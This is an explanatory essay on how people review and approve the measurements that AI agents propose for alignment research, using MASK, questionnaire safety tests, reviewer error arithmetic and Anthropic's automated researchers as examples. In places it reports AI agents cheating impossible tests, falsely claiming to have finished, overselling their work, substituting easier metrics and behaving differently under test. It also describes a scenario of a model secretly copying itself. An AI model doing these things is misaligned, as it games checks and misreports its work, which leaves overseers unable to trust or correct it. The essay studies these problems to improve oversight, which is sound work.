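# Human approval of the measurements AI agents propose for alignment research

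## What it means for a person to approve an AI's measurement of alignment

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Much of it consists of experiments in which researchers put a language model (a system that learns from text and produces text in reply) in some situation and record whether it lies, flatters the user or resists correction. AI agents, which are language models with the software to run code and use other tools over many steps, now carry out part of this work. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes an early stage in which people choose the targets while agents optimise models against alignment metrics and generate test environments. It also sketches a later stage in which agents invent the metrics.

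An agent that designs a study of deception has to decide what counts as deception. For people to stay in charge of the research, someone has to review that decision and accept or reject it. This is difficult because what the study measures can change almost entirely while the word "deception" stays in its title.

### From a property to a number

Honesty is a construct, a property that researchers want to study but cannot observe directly. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a critique of AI testing, draws on the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who argued in 1955 that a test of such a property needs its own kind of validation. A score has construct validity if it tracks the construct.

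Researchers who want to improve a model's mathematics can train it, test it and train it again. Alignment researchers most want to know whether an advanced system will take harmful actions once people rely on it, but, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, they can't safely test this by putting the system where it could do serious harm and watching. They therefore use proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for the construct, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and readings of a model's internal activity. Someone then has to judge how relevant the proxy is to the real concern.

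An operational definition is the full procedure that turns a construct into a number, and that number is a metric. People do not have a strong record of justifying the definitions behind their benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring method. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that only 38% of the safety benchmarks it reviewed explicitly ground their definitions or proxies in an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard. *The Benchmark Trap* cites an earlier review, by Bean and colleagues, in which more than half of the benchmarks used a contested definition or none. So an agent's proposal will often be compared with a human definition that nobody validated either.

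### The layers of a definition

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is designed to measure lying in language models and is a convenient example to analyze part by part.

Approval starts from a statement of the behaviour being measured. MASK defines lying as making a statement that differs from the model's own belief, with the intent that a receiver believe it. To find the belief, the researchers ask the model about the same fact three times in a neutral way, add two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts, and credit the model with a belief only if its answers are consistent. A model that holds a false belief and repeats it is inaccurate but honest. Ren and colleagues chose this definition because many supposed honesty tests compare answers with the facts, which rewards a model for knowing more. A reviewer should notice that the definition covers false assertions but not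 misleading silence, and that the researchers infer the intent to mislead from the design of the scenarios instead of checking for it in each answer.

MASK has 1,500 test cases, 500 of which its makers keep private. Each pairs a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, with a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it. People wrote these pressure prompts because automatic generation had produced poor and repetitive ones in early trials. One language model filtered the prompts, another wrote the factual propositions and the neutral belief questions, and two together supplied the correct answers, with a person stepping in where they disagreed. The lead authors then reviewed nearly every example by hand.

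Changing the test cases can change the results a great deal, even when the description of the behaviour stays the same. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, had a language model write new scenarios from the descriptions of nine existing evaluations, then measured the same models again. The new results correlated with the old at only +0.14 on average, where 1 would mean perfect agreement about which conditions bring out more of the behaviour. One evaluation, of harmful conduct by agents, reached +0.56, and noise in the new measurements may partly explain the lower correlations for the others. Even so, the results are a reason not to treat machine-written cases as interchangeable with the originals.

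The scoring rule determines how an output becomes a mark. In MASK, a judge model (a language model that grades outputs using a written rubric) identifies which version of the fact each response asserts, and a program compares that statement with the tested model's belief. The strict rubric counts "all scientific evidence indicates" as an assertion, but not "some people say". When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, the final verdicts matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time.

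Refusals need their own rule because a model under pressure often doesn't give a clear answer. MASK records these cases separately and doesn't count them as lies.

Aggregation turns many marks into one number. MASK's main figure uses one run of each pressure prompt, but an appendix also reports a stricter version in which a lie on any of ten runs counts. In the early-2025 figures, GPT-4o lied on 44.5% of examples by the ordinary count and 63.0% by the stricter one. Users of Inspect Evals' *MASK*, a public implementation of the benchmark, can change the number of runs. Aggregation can also combine whole benchmarks. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a safety test, notes that the HELM Safety suite averages five benchmarks into one score, which people commonly read as a measure of a model's safety.

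The last thing a person approves is the threshold. For example, xAI updated its risk management framework in August 2025 (xAI, 2025). A critical LessWrong post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, quotes the framework's criterion for deployment as a dishonesty rate "of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". GPT-4o would have met that criterion on the single-run count but not on the ten-run count.

An agent can propose or change any of these layers without changing the name of the property being measured. It might tell the judge to treat a hedged falsehood as non-committal, or drop the scenarios that the judge finds hard to grade, and the results table would still label the score "honesty". This doesn't require bad intent. Bowkis and colleagues observe that even a task that looks clear-cut, such as searching automatically for bad behaviour, involves judgement calls about which behaviours to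 look for, how to build the environment, how to interpret what the model did and how to present the results. (Outright metric substitution, where a research agent replaces the required metric with one it can satisfy more easily, is a cruder problem.) People also create mismatches between a measurement and its name without an agent's help. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that the accuracy score of BBQ, a test of social bias, ranks models more like the reasoning benchmarks do than like the other bias benchmarks do, so the score may be measuring reasoning even though it is labelled as bias.

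### A worked example

In an invented case, a team asks a model 100 questions that it knows the right answers to, each with some pressure to answer falsely. At first the model lies on 40 and tells the truth on 60. An agent then trains the model to lie less. Afterwards the model lies on 20, tells the truth on 20 and evades 60.

| Invented data | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Lies | 40 | 20 |
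| True answers | 60 | 20 |
| Evasions | 0 | 60 |
| Lies as a share of all questions | 40% | 20% |
| Lies as a share of committed answers | 40% | 50% |
| True answers as a share of all questions | 60% | 20% |

A firm that mainly fears its chatbot stating falsehoods would measure lies as a share of all questions, and by that measure the training worked. Someone deciding how far to trust the model's answers needs the share of lies among the answers it commits to, which is now 20 out of 40. By that measure, the model has got worse. A user who only wants to know the fact gets it a third as often as before.

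All three percentages are calculated correctly from the same answers, but each measures a different aspect of honesty. An agent could accurately report that lying had halved. If the study was meant to find out whether the model had become more willing to tell the truth under pressure, that metric would measure the wrong thing, and the person approving it would not see the problem without the count of evasions.

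This change would raise the invented model's MASK honesty score from 60 to 80, because the score is one minus the share of lies across all examples, including those the model evades. In the LessWrong discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, a reader proposed counting only committed answers. One of the benchmark's authors replied that a model that always evades should register as 0% lying, in the sense of telling outright falsehoods, but conceded that lies of omission are also classed as evasions, even though they manipulate what the user believes. That seems a reasonable defence of the score as a measure of lying, but it is a weaker defence of calling the score "honesty".

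Real results show the same pattern. Of all the models Ren and colleagues tested, the small Llama 3.2 1B had the lowest rate of lies (13.1%) and also the lowest rate of honest answers (13.9%). On the score as defined, it beats Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 86.9 to 73.4. Among committed answers, however, lies make up about 49% for Llama and 36% for Claude. These models are long out of date, but the arithmetic still applies. To their credit, the researchers report both rates, which makes this recalculation possible.

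The choice also affects a scientific conclusion. Ren and colleagues report that models trained with more computing power score lower on honesty. One possible reason is that small models often have no consistent belief to contradict, and so can't be caught lying. When the researchers left out cases where the model had no consistent belief, the negative correlation weakened, and on the ten-run version of the score it disappeared. Whether a reader concludes that larger models are less honest therefore depends on which version they accept, though none of the versions shows that larger models are more honest.

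### The dispute over questionnaires

Many safety tests describe a situation to a language model in a few sentences and ask what it would do, or which action is right. People use the answers to draw conclusions about AI agents, but there is disagreement about whether the tests can support those conclusions. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that they cannot.

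The paper argues that reading a questionnaire score as "safety" requires two assumptions. The first is that the answers carry over to the same model once it operates inside a scaffold, the software that gives an agent its tools, memory and instructions. The second is that the behaviour carries over across the situations the agent will meet. The paper focuses on the first assumption and compares the two settings in an example. In the questionnaire, the model reads that its company will retire it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is asked whether it will. The agent instead receives a stream of lunch plans, a fire safety policy, office chatter and a cheerful email about an upgrade. It would have to work out for itself that the upgrade means its replacement, and nobody gives it a yes-or-no choice. Agents also act over many steps, respond to what happens and reason using stored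 notes, so a single reply to a short text leaves out much of what they do.

Their evidence includes experiments in which models refused harmful requests in chat but often carried them out when running as agents. They concede that the case is preliminary and that this is still an open empirical question.

Other studies give the questionnaires some support, but mostly for predicting text replies rather than agents' actions. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, asked five models to rank organisations and causes by preference, then asked for donation advice in separate sessions. The correlations between preferences and advice were between 0.94 and 0.98, and the models refused more often when the request concerned something they liked less. On complex agent tasks, the researchers found no effect of preference on performance. This could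 mean that stated preferences don't affect agents' behaviour, or only that models don't underperform when a cause they dislike stands to benefit. Ren and colleagues also found that models whose stated preferences favour honesty lie less often on MASK, but MASK also tests only text replies, without tools.

More direct evidence on prediction mostly favours the critics. Blandfort and Pawar asked twelve models how often they would show a given behaviour and compared the forecasts with measured rates. The correlation was +0.04 when the models had only a description of the situation. Showing a model the exact test questions raised it to +0.24, but asking the same model about "capable AI agents in general" did as well, at +0.28. Asking models about themselves mainly made their answers more flattering. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) likewise reports weak and sometimes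 negative relations between models' self-ratings and their choices in scenarios. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment in questionnaire-type tasks than in strategic games. Neither finding settles the question for full agents, because scenarios and games are simpler than deployment. But if models' answers don't carry over to these simpler settings, it would be surprising if they carried over reliably to deployment.

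Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that a well-designed questionnaire may be valid for narrow risks in a chat setting. Wider use could also be justified if the questionnaire catches models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave, across a range of scaffolds and situations. Approval means very little unless the person specifies the use, because the same questionnaire might deserve approval for a chatbot but not for an agent with access to a company's email.

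### Reviewing, contesting and signing off

"Approval" tends to cover three different acts. Reviewing means examining a proposed operational definition layer by layer against the construct and the intended use, and producing an assessment that commits nobody to anything. Contesting means raising an objection that somebody has to answer, such as the LessWrong reader's case for a different denominator. Signing off, or ratification, means that a person with the power to refuse decides, after review, that the definition may stand for the construct in a stated use.

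A person can perform one of these acts without the others. The LessWrong reader reviewed and contested MASK's score and received a reasoned reply, but had no say over the benchmark. The objection in the post about xAI's threshold, that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, came two weeks after xAI had published the framework. A manager who signs a form without opening the rubric has formally approved the measurement but has not reviewed it.

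*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) proposes that anyone judging a definition of artificial general intelligence ask who wrote it, who has a material interest in the result, who certifies it, who can verify it from outside and who may revise it. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone and calls for independent tests, so the questions are still a proposal rather than a proven tool. They apply fairly well to alignment research, though. An agent that writes the metric for judging its own work is both the author and an interested party. If it may also revise the metric after a person approves it, that person's approval may apply to a definition no longer in use.

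Approval seems to require four things to be more than a formality, and the most obvious is information. In the invented example, a person who sees only "lies fell from 40% to 20%" cannot discover the problem, however careful they are. They would need to see the counts of every outcome, the rubric and some of the graded answers.

Competence is harder to guarantee. The people who wrote MASK's pressure prompts were trained and had to pass a quiz first, because the distinctions between kinds of lie are subtle. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research contains many hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. For such tasks, an expert's approval does not establish that the work is correct. A competent reviewer can also approve, in good faith, a measure of something that turns out not to be a single trait.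 *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* applies the principle that a test can measure a property only if the property exists, and examines whether a model's tendency to decline harmful requests is a single trait.

Time matters because a measurement's definition is long when every layer is included. For MASK, the lead authors read nearly every example, and independent auditors also checked a sample of 10% of the human-written tasks. That was for one benchmark, and even a laboratory that checks every benchmark before using it in a study would have to check again whenever an agent changed a layer.

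The remaining condition is the power to refuse, which depends more on the organisation than on the reviewer. A refusal has to stop the study, or at least stop anyone from reporting its result under the name of the construct. It also has to come before an agent has spent weeks hill-climbing on the metric (repeatedly changing its method to raise the score). After that, refusing the definition means discarding the work, and a reviewer who knows this will find reasons to accept the definition.

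## Arguments about whether human approval can be relied on

A competent reviewer with full information, enough time and the power to refuse could still approve a bad metric. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that this is likely when AI agents do the research. They set sabotage aside and consider agents that may cut corners or cheat on a test but aren't "scheming", by which the paper means covertly pursuing a hidden objective. If the argument is right, approval can fail even when neither the people nor the agents are trying to deceive anyone.

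### How errors get past review

The argument starts from what a developer wants at the end of the research, an estimate of how likely the next AI agent is to be scheming. Bowkis and colleagues call this estimate an overall safety assessment. It has to rest on proxies, so somebody must judge what a good score on a proxy implies about the agent.

Whether people can check that judgement depends on the type of task. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. On a fuzzy task, reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though they would struggle to write down a rule for it. Bowkis and colleagues class choosing and interpreting alignment proxies as fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise.

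Developers train agents partly on human approval, so if human judges tend to miss a certain kind of error, training rewards work that contains it. People who later review the agent's research tend to miss the same kind of error. Because they catch the errors that are easier for people to notice, the ones left in the approved work are mostly those that people miss.

Mistaken approval would matter less in many other fields, because later work exposes earlier errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, until experiment and then special relativity led them to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct an overly optimistic assessment, because a developer could deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating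 capabilities*, suggests that lacking this kind of safe feedback may be part of what makes a task fuzzy.

Classifying the choice of metrics as a hard-to-supervise task assumes much of what is in dispute, because the definition of such tasks already includes flawed human judgement. The history of science shows that experts can be wrong together for decades, but it doesn't show how often they are wrong about a particular rubric. The claim that human judgement is unreliable probably holds for some layers of an operational definition and not for others. A reviewer who has the count of evasions can easily see how excluding them from the denominator changes the result. It is much harder to judge whether an invented office scenario predicts what an agent will do in a real office, and the reviewer may never find out.

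### Why an AI's mistakes may be harder to see

People also choose bad metrics, so anyone making this argument needs a reason to think agents are worse. Bowkis and colleagues give several, of which optimisation pressure matters most here. They think training shapes AI research towards human approval more strongly than careers and peer review shape human research, though human researchers also learn what reviewers like. Before present-day agents existed, a comment on *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* described the likely failure as getting something designed to look good to human supervisors without being good.

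Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would make. In the paper's example, an agent writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Someone reviewing the rubric and the scenarios might never look at the file name. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model could recognise a test from details that a human reviewer wouldn't think to check. But once somebody has noticed the file name, it is trivial to fix, and a laboratory can add file names to its checklist, so strange mistakes do the most damage while they are new.

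Human approval could also become less reliable as the research develops. Agents produce more work, which puts reviewers under pressure to go faster. A method for aligning a system much more capable than people might depend on arguments that people can't follow at all, though this matters little for today's honesty tests, whose rubrics are in plain English.

The paper cites the developers' own tests as evidence. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes similar behaviour in everyday use, where AIs oversell their work and play down problems, mostly on larger and harder tasks. These observations make it plausible that agents will propose metrics that make their own results look better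 than they are. They can't show how often a reviewer would approve such a metric, because they only include errors that somebody noticed. Bowkis and colleagues say that many current errors are relatively easy to catch.

A flaw in a metric also does more damage than most other errors, because it affects every project that uses the metric, whereas a coding error usually spoils one result. For now, agents such as Anthropic's automated researchers optimise against metrics that people wrote. Bowkis and colleagues argue that once agents write the metrics too, any flaw in one will pass into all the research that optimises against it. If ten teams try to reduce lies as a share of all questions, several may independently find that training a model to evade questions works very well, and their agreement would look like replication.

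### Selection in numbers

Suppose agents propose 1,000 metrics, 10% of them flawed, and reviewers wrongly reject 10% of the sound ones. If reviewers catch 80% of the flawed metrics, about 2.4% of the metrics they approve are flawed. If they catch only 30%, that share rises to about 8%.

| Invented data | Reviewers catch 80% | Reviewers catch 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed metrics proposed | 100 | 100 |
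| Flawed metrics approved | 20 | 70 |
| Sound metrics approved | 810 | 810 |
| Flawed share of approved metrics | 2.4% | about 8% |

In general, if *p* is the flawed share of proposals, *c* the catch rate and *f* the rate of wrongly rejecting sound metrics, the flawed share of approved metrics is

*p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

When reviewers approve sound and flawed metrics at the same rate (*c* = *f*), the share of sound metrics among those approved is *p*, the same as among the proposals, so approval carries no information. If flawed metrics look better to reviewers than sound ones, *c* falls below *f* and the approved pool is worse than the proposals were. This is the extreme case of optimisation pressure. It could well happen, because a flawed metric that produces clean, steadily rising scores may appeal to reviewers more than a sound one with messy results.

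The calculation assumes that every metric is either flawed or sound, regardless of how it is used. It also assumes that the share of flawed proposals and the rate of wrongful rejection stay fixed when the catch rate falls, and that each metric is reviewed only once. The single-review assumption matters a good deal in practice. If an agent can resubmit a rejected metric twice, and each review independently has the original 80% chance of catching a flawed metric, 49 of the 100 flawed metrics are eventually approved, along with nearly all the sound ones. The flawed share of approved metrics then rises from 2.4% to about 5%.

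A falling catch rate doesn't by itself mean that more errors get through. Suppose that 80 of the 100 flawed metrics have crude flaws and 20 have subtle ones, and that reviewers catch 74 of the crude and 6 of the subtle, which is again an 80% catch rate. Subtle flaws then account for 20 of the 100 flawed metrics proposed and 14 of the 20 approved. Now suppose agents learn from their rejections to stop making crude errors, so the catch rate falls to the 30% that reviewers manage on subtle flaws. If the agents propose sound metrics in place of the crudely flawed ones, only the 20 subtly flawed metrics remain, and the flawed share of approved metrics falls to about 1.6%. If they learn instead to turn crude flaws into subtle ones, reviewers face 100 subtly flawed metrics, and the share rises to about 8%.

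The catch rate is 30% in both cases. Much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists is about which case training will produce, and an experiment that measured only how many planted errors reviewers find could not distinguish the two cases.

The share of research affected can also differ from the share of metrics that are flawed. Researchers can easily improve their scores on a metric with a loophole, which may make it popular. If they used each flawed metric three times as often as each sound one, the 8% of metrics with flaws would account for about 21% of the studies.

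### Ten papers that share one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues also consider what happens when each piece of research is correct up to its stated uncertainty, but somebody combines the pieces badly. They imagine an agent that has written ten papers, each giving evidence that its successor isn't scheming. Taken as independent evidence, the papers make scheming look very unlikely. But all ten may assume the persona selection model, which is roughly the idea that training picks out one character from the many that a language model has learned to imitate. If that is the wrong way to understand the agent, all ten papers can mislead at once.

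Suppose each of ten papers has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the risks are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million, but if the only risk is that an assumption they all share is false, the chance is 20%. A person could review each paper carefully, agree with its stated uncertainty, and still underestimate the chance that all ten mislead by a factor of about two million by treating the risks as independent.

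Many results can depend on a shared operational definition, just as they can on the persona selection model. Ten studies of deception that use the same rubric provide much less evidence than ten independent tests of whether a model deceives people, because if the rubric counts the wrong thing, all ten studies do. Reviewers who see the studies one at a time may never ask about the shared rubric. It would help if they asked which other results depend on each definition they approve.

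Bowkis and colleagues list other sources of correlation that are harder to trace than shared definitions. Copies of an agent have the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and agents trained against the same reward model inherit its biases. Human reviewers share biases too. Dependencies can also exist within a group of papers when no two of them are related, so comparing papers in pairs isn't enough. An agent could instead pick a few key papers for people to read closely, but the review would then depend on the agent's judgement of which papers are key.

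A commenter on Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) argues that individual scientists often judge badly, but science normally has some protection because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other. Research by one model or a few closely related ones loses that protection. The commenter adds that judgement calls occur throughout the work, even in what to plot and which patterns to mention, so nobody can identify the risky ones and check only those. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied that he expects people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, which would let them notice correlated errors and adjust the instructions, and that most of the small judgement calls arguably don't matter much. He may well be right about what to plot, but his reply is weaker for definitions, because a decision about how to count evasions can look small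 and still reverse the result.

### Research that experiments or proofs can check

The more hopeful writers accept that some alignment research is hard to evaluate, but they think that a lot of it isn't, and that people can use the easier part to make progress on the rest. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number-go-up" work, people mainly check whether a clear quantitative metric improved. In normal science, people also ask whether an experiment was well designed and whether a hypothesis fits the data, and they can test the answers against new data or check them with mathematics. In conceptual research they can do neither, so they have to rely on thinking and arguing.

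Carlsmith notes that people have a fairly strong record of evaluating normal science and a much weaker one in philosophy or predicting the future. He argues that much alignment research is normal science. Researchers have shown, for example, that a model trained to write insecure code becomes misaligned in other ways, and that punishing bad intentions in a model's written reasoning can hide the bad behaviour without removing it. Other groups can repeat such experiments quickly and look inside the models, so they have better access to their subject than neuroscientists have to the brain. On this view, agents could do much empirical work that people can evaluate, including work on better ways to evaluate everything else.

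This is a serious answer to general pessimism about automated research, but it helps less with deciding whether to approve a definition. An experiment can show conclusively that a training method halved the score on an honesty test without showing that the test measures honesty. Carlsmith concedes that people still have to interpret results, and that a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) is partly a conceptual project. Interpreting the results still requires a judgement about the definition.

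But experiments can inform that judgement too. A team can check whether a proposed honesty metric gives low scores to models the team has deliberately trained to lie, or whether the metric predicts lying in a different setting. Each check needs its own definition of lying, but this regress can end in cases that few reviewers would dispute. For example, a model might conclude in its private reasoning that the answer is 40, then tell the user 60 in order to mislead them. Agreement on such cases narrows the dispute about others, such as silence and evasion.

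Carlsmith also distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. Reviewers usually do both. A detective believes a detailed alibi partly because it is consistent and partly because the suspect seems unlikely to be able to invent one that good. Similarly, researchers give a colleague's metric some credit because they know the colleague was trying to get it right. Carlsmith thinks this kind of evidence may be harder to get for AIs. The same metric may therefore deserve a closer reading when an agent wrote it, and a reviewer who applies the habits of ordinary peer review will probably check too little.

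AI could help with the reading. One approach breaks a large judgement into smaller ones that people can check, and another has two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. Carlsmith considers it an open question how far such methods can go, and doubts, for instance, that they would let a crowd of untrained workers assess new research in string theory. Bowkis and colleagues object that some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy. For example, "How relevant is this experiment to whether the agent is scheming?" is only one part of an assessment, but answering it still requires someone to judge how good a proxy is. They accept that breaking up a judgement is still useful as long as each part is easier than the whole. Reviewing a definition layer by layer seems to meet that condition.

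The definition is a more direct problem when people train agents on an easier task and hope the skill carries over. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training an agent to predict the results of existing honesty evaluations, in the hope that it will learn to design good honesty experiments. The agent might learn a lot about what causes models to lie. But if the existing evaluations reward evasion, it would learn to predict high scores for evasive answers, and nothing in its training would indicate a problem.

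### Standard testbeds and scores

Marks's *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* proposes an agreed metric for alignment auditing, the branch of alignment research that investigates models for worrying behaviours or goals. In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden flaw, and an investigator who doesn't know the flaw tries to find it. When the investigator is an AI agent, researchers can run the game many times with different tools and compare how often the agent succeeds with each. Marks suggests that auditing researchers should make it their job to build tools that raise this success rate on a standard set of games.

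Marks gives the example of model diffing, or finding out how two models differ. Researchers usually test a diffing technique by applying it to some models and judging whether the results look right. Marks would instead give the technique to an auditing agent and measure whether the agent more often discovers, for example, that training on insecure code has made a model broadly misaligned. Other people could repeat this measurement, and a team could no longer invent a custom test that happens to suit its own method.

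Games in which people plant a flaw for the agent to find are especially useful for approval because those people know the right answer. They can tell whether the agent found the flaw, and they decide what counts as success before it starts work. A reviewer can then approve one set of games for many studies instead of a new metric for each.

People now make the judgement about definitions when they design the games. They have to decide which flaws to plant, how well the model should hide them, and whether the result resembles a model that a developer might produce by accident. When Marks wrote the post, his group had only one high-quality environment for open-ended audits, and had to use it both to develop the auditing agent and to test it. He estimated that the model in that environment had taken 8 to 12 months of a researcher's full-time work, though he guessed that he could by then make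 a similar one in 1.5 to 3 months. He also warned of a "huge risk" of developing techniques that work only on planted flaws, and suggested adding cases that nobody planted, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for flattering its users.

One reader argued that bad metrics are worse than none because they lead people astray, and that young researchers should try to understand misalignment instead of optimising proxies that someone else designed. Marks agreed about bad metrics in general but asked for reasons to think that this one was bad. A second reader gave a possible reason. Even if an audit found the planted problem every time, this reader would hesitate to call a new model aligned for passing it, because the dangerous patterns in a real model might take a form that the audit can't detect. A third worried that current models are so poor at keeping secrets that they are easily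 caught by methods that would fail against the systems people fear most.

These objections seem right about what a pass can prove, but they don't show that the testbed is a bad idea. If reviewers have to make a doubtful judgement somewhere, it is better to make it once, in public, with time for people to object, than silently in hundreds of separate studies. However, a mistake in the shared standard reaches everybody, which is the spreading problem again, with people making the mistake. Standard tests may also draw attention away from whatever is hard to score. *Benchmarking real work* argues that benchmarks already oversample tasks on which models can hill-climb, because they are easier to turn into benchmarks.

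Leike is more confident that the field can do without perfect metrics. He says that researchers can already measure progress in several areas, and that in others they could write a rubric, have agents optimise against it, and refine it until it is hard enough to exploit that the agents produce something interesting. People would not have to get the definition right at the first attempt. Repeated refinement also seems a more realistic model of approval than a single decision. However, someone has to recognise exploits when they appear, so each round still depends on how often people catch them.

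Leike's own examples support both sides. In areas such as weak-to-strong generalisation, where a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one, the measure is performance gap recovered, which is how much of the gap between the two models' abilities the training closes. Calculating it requires tasks with known answers, so someone still has to judge whether the result carries over to tasks without them. To measure the alignment of finished models, he relies on automated auditing, in which a judge model scores the conversations. He calls this very imperfect but the best metric available. He also reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although his team focused part of its research on them for much of 2025. He writes that once people can no longer understand what models do, the work will feel like hill-climbing on a test that "you can't look at and don't fully trust".

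### Discretion and trust

A more philosophical argument is that checking is the wrong goal, or at least an unattainable one. It rests on a distinction between specifying what counts as misalignment and testing for it. People can fairly safely leave the testing to an AI once there is a standard to test against. But principles such as "be honest" or "avoid harm" are too general to settle every case, so whoever applies them needs discretion, the freedom to decide cases that the rules leave open. If people hand over that discretion, they can't verify those decisions against a rule and have to trust whoever makes them.

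The argument draws on the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen, who thinks it is reasonable that scientists constantly depend on results they have no time to reproduce, because other people can question a researcher's procedures and hold the researcher responsible. She concludes that people can rely on an AI but can't trust it, because it can't be held accountable in this way. Defenders of delegation answer that trust needs only some of what accountability provides. They ask for a system that can handle cases the rules don't cover, does so predictably, and accepts correction when people find a mistake.

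The point about discretion seems correct, and it limits what a reviewer's approval can cover. Suppose a reviewer approves a rubric under which a judge model marks misleading answers as deceptive. The model then reads an answer that praises a medicine but leaves out its side effects. The rubric doesn't specify whether this omission is misleading, so the judge model makes a decision that the reviewer hasn't approved. The reviewer would learn more from reading a sample of such borderline decisions than from rereading the rubric.

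The argument that people can trust AI agents because they must leave them some discretion is less convincing. To find out whether an AI handles unusual cases predictably and accepts correction, somebody has to measure those properties, which requires approved definitions of them. Both properties would be hard to establish if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. People have to delegate some decisions, but that doesn't tell them which ones are safe to delegate. When a metric will determine whether a developer releases a system, trusting the agent's judgement seems a poor substitute for showing reviewers the cases that the agent found difficult.

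### The missing quantities

None of these writers estimates how likely a human reviewer is to approve a flawed metric. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI errors are likely to be harder to spot than human ones, but they don't estimate how much harder. The difference could be small, for example if reviewers catch 80% of flaws in human proposals and 78% in those of agents, or it could be large enough to matter a great deal. Carlsmith's more hopeful argument from the record of normal science also leaves open how well that record carries over to machine-written research. In the discussion of *Automation collapse*, an earlier post on testing automated alignment research empirically, one participant says that the field lacks well-developed arguments that people can recognise correct automated safety work at all.

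To replace the invented numbers above with real ones, researchers would need to know how often proposed metrics are flawed, how often reviewers catch the flawed ones, and how often reviewers reject sound ones. They would need these rates separately for metrics proposed by agents and metrics written by people. They would also need to know how often different agents and reviewers make the same errors.

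Several experiments that Bowkis and colleagues propose would supply some of this evidence. In one, an agent hides errors in a collection of research papers and a second team tries to find them with AI help. In another, non-experts review work on which experts already know the answer, so that researchers can measure how much different kinds of help improve the non-experts' judgement. Carlsmith similarly suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and testing whether AI assistance helps people notice them. Such studies would measure how often people catch errors, but only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. Bowkis and colleagues' argument is mainly about errors that people don't think of, and researchers may learn about those only when a metric that reviewers approved later turns out to be wrong.

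## Laboratory reports on who chooses the measurements

Laboratory reports describe who wrote the metrics in automated research and what checks people made, though they can't supply these missing rates. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published accounts of several relevant systems. Two studies used automated alignment researchers (AARs), agents that propose, run and revise alignment experiments with little human help, to look for better training methods. Petri and Bloom are tools that test models for bad behaviour, and A3 is an agent that trains it out of them. The systems differ in how many layers of the operational definition people write.

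| System | What people set | What AI sets | Human check of the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong study (April 2026) | Task, data, score | Training methods | Researchers built the data and removed shortcuts |
| Ten-failure study (August 2026) | Benchmarks, aggregation, pass rules | Training methods and data | About 25 examples and 25 responses per benchmark |
| Petri, in the ten-failure study | Instructions and rubric | Scenarios, conversations, marks | None described for the judge model |
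| A3 (March 2026) | One example of bad behaviour, target rates | Test cases, training and test split, marks | None described for the judge model |
| Bloom (December 2025) | Description of the behaviour, threshold | Scenarios, conversations, marks | Researchers marked 40 transcripts by hand |

### Supervising a stronger model

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents a problem that stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A small language model, the teacher, labels training examples for a larger one, the student, and gets many of the labels wrong. The agents have to find a way to train the student to do as well as it would have with correct labels.

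The score is performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the same student reaches when trained on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% of the test questions right, the student gets 75%, and the ceiling is 80%, then the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0. Because PGR is a ratio, each percentage point changes it more when the gap between teacher and ceiling is small. If the ceiling were 62%, a single point would be worth 0.5. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing two models with a substantial gap between them.

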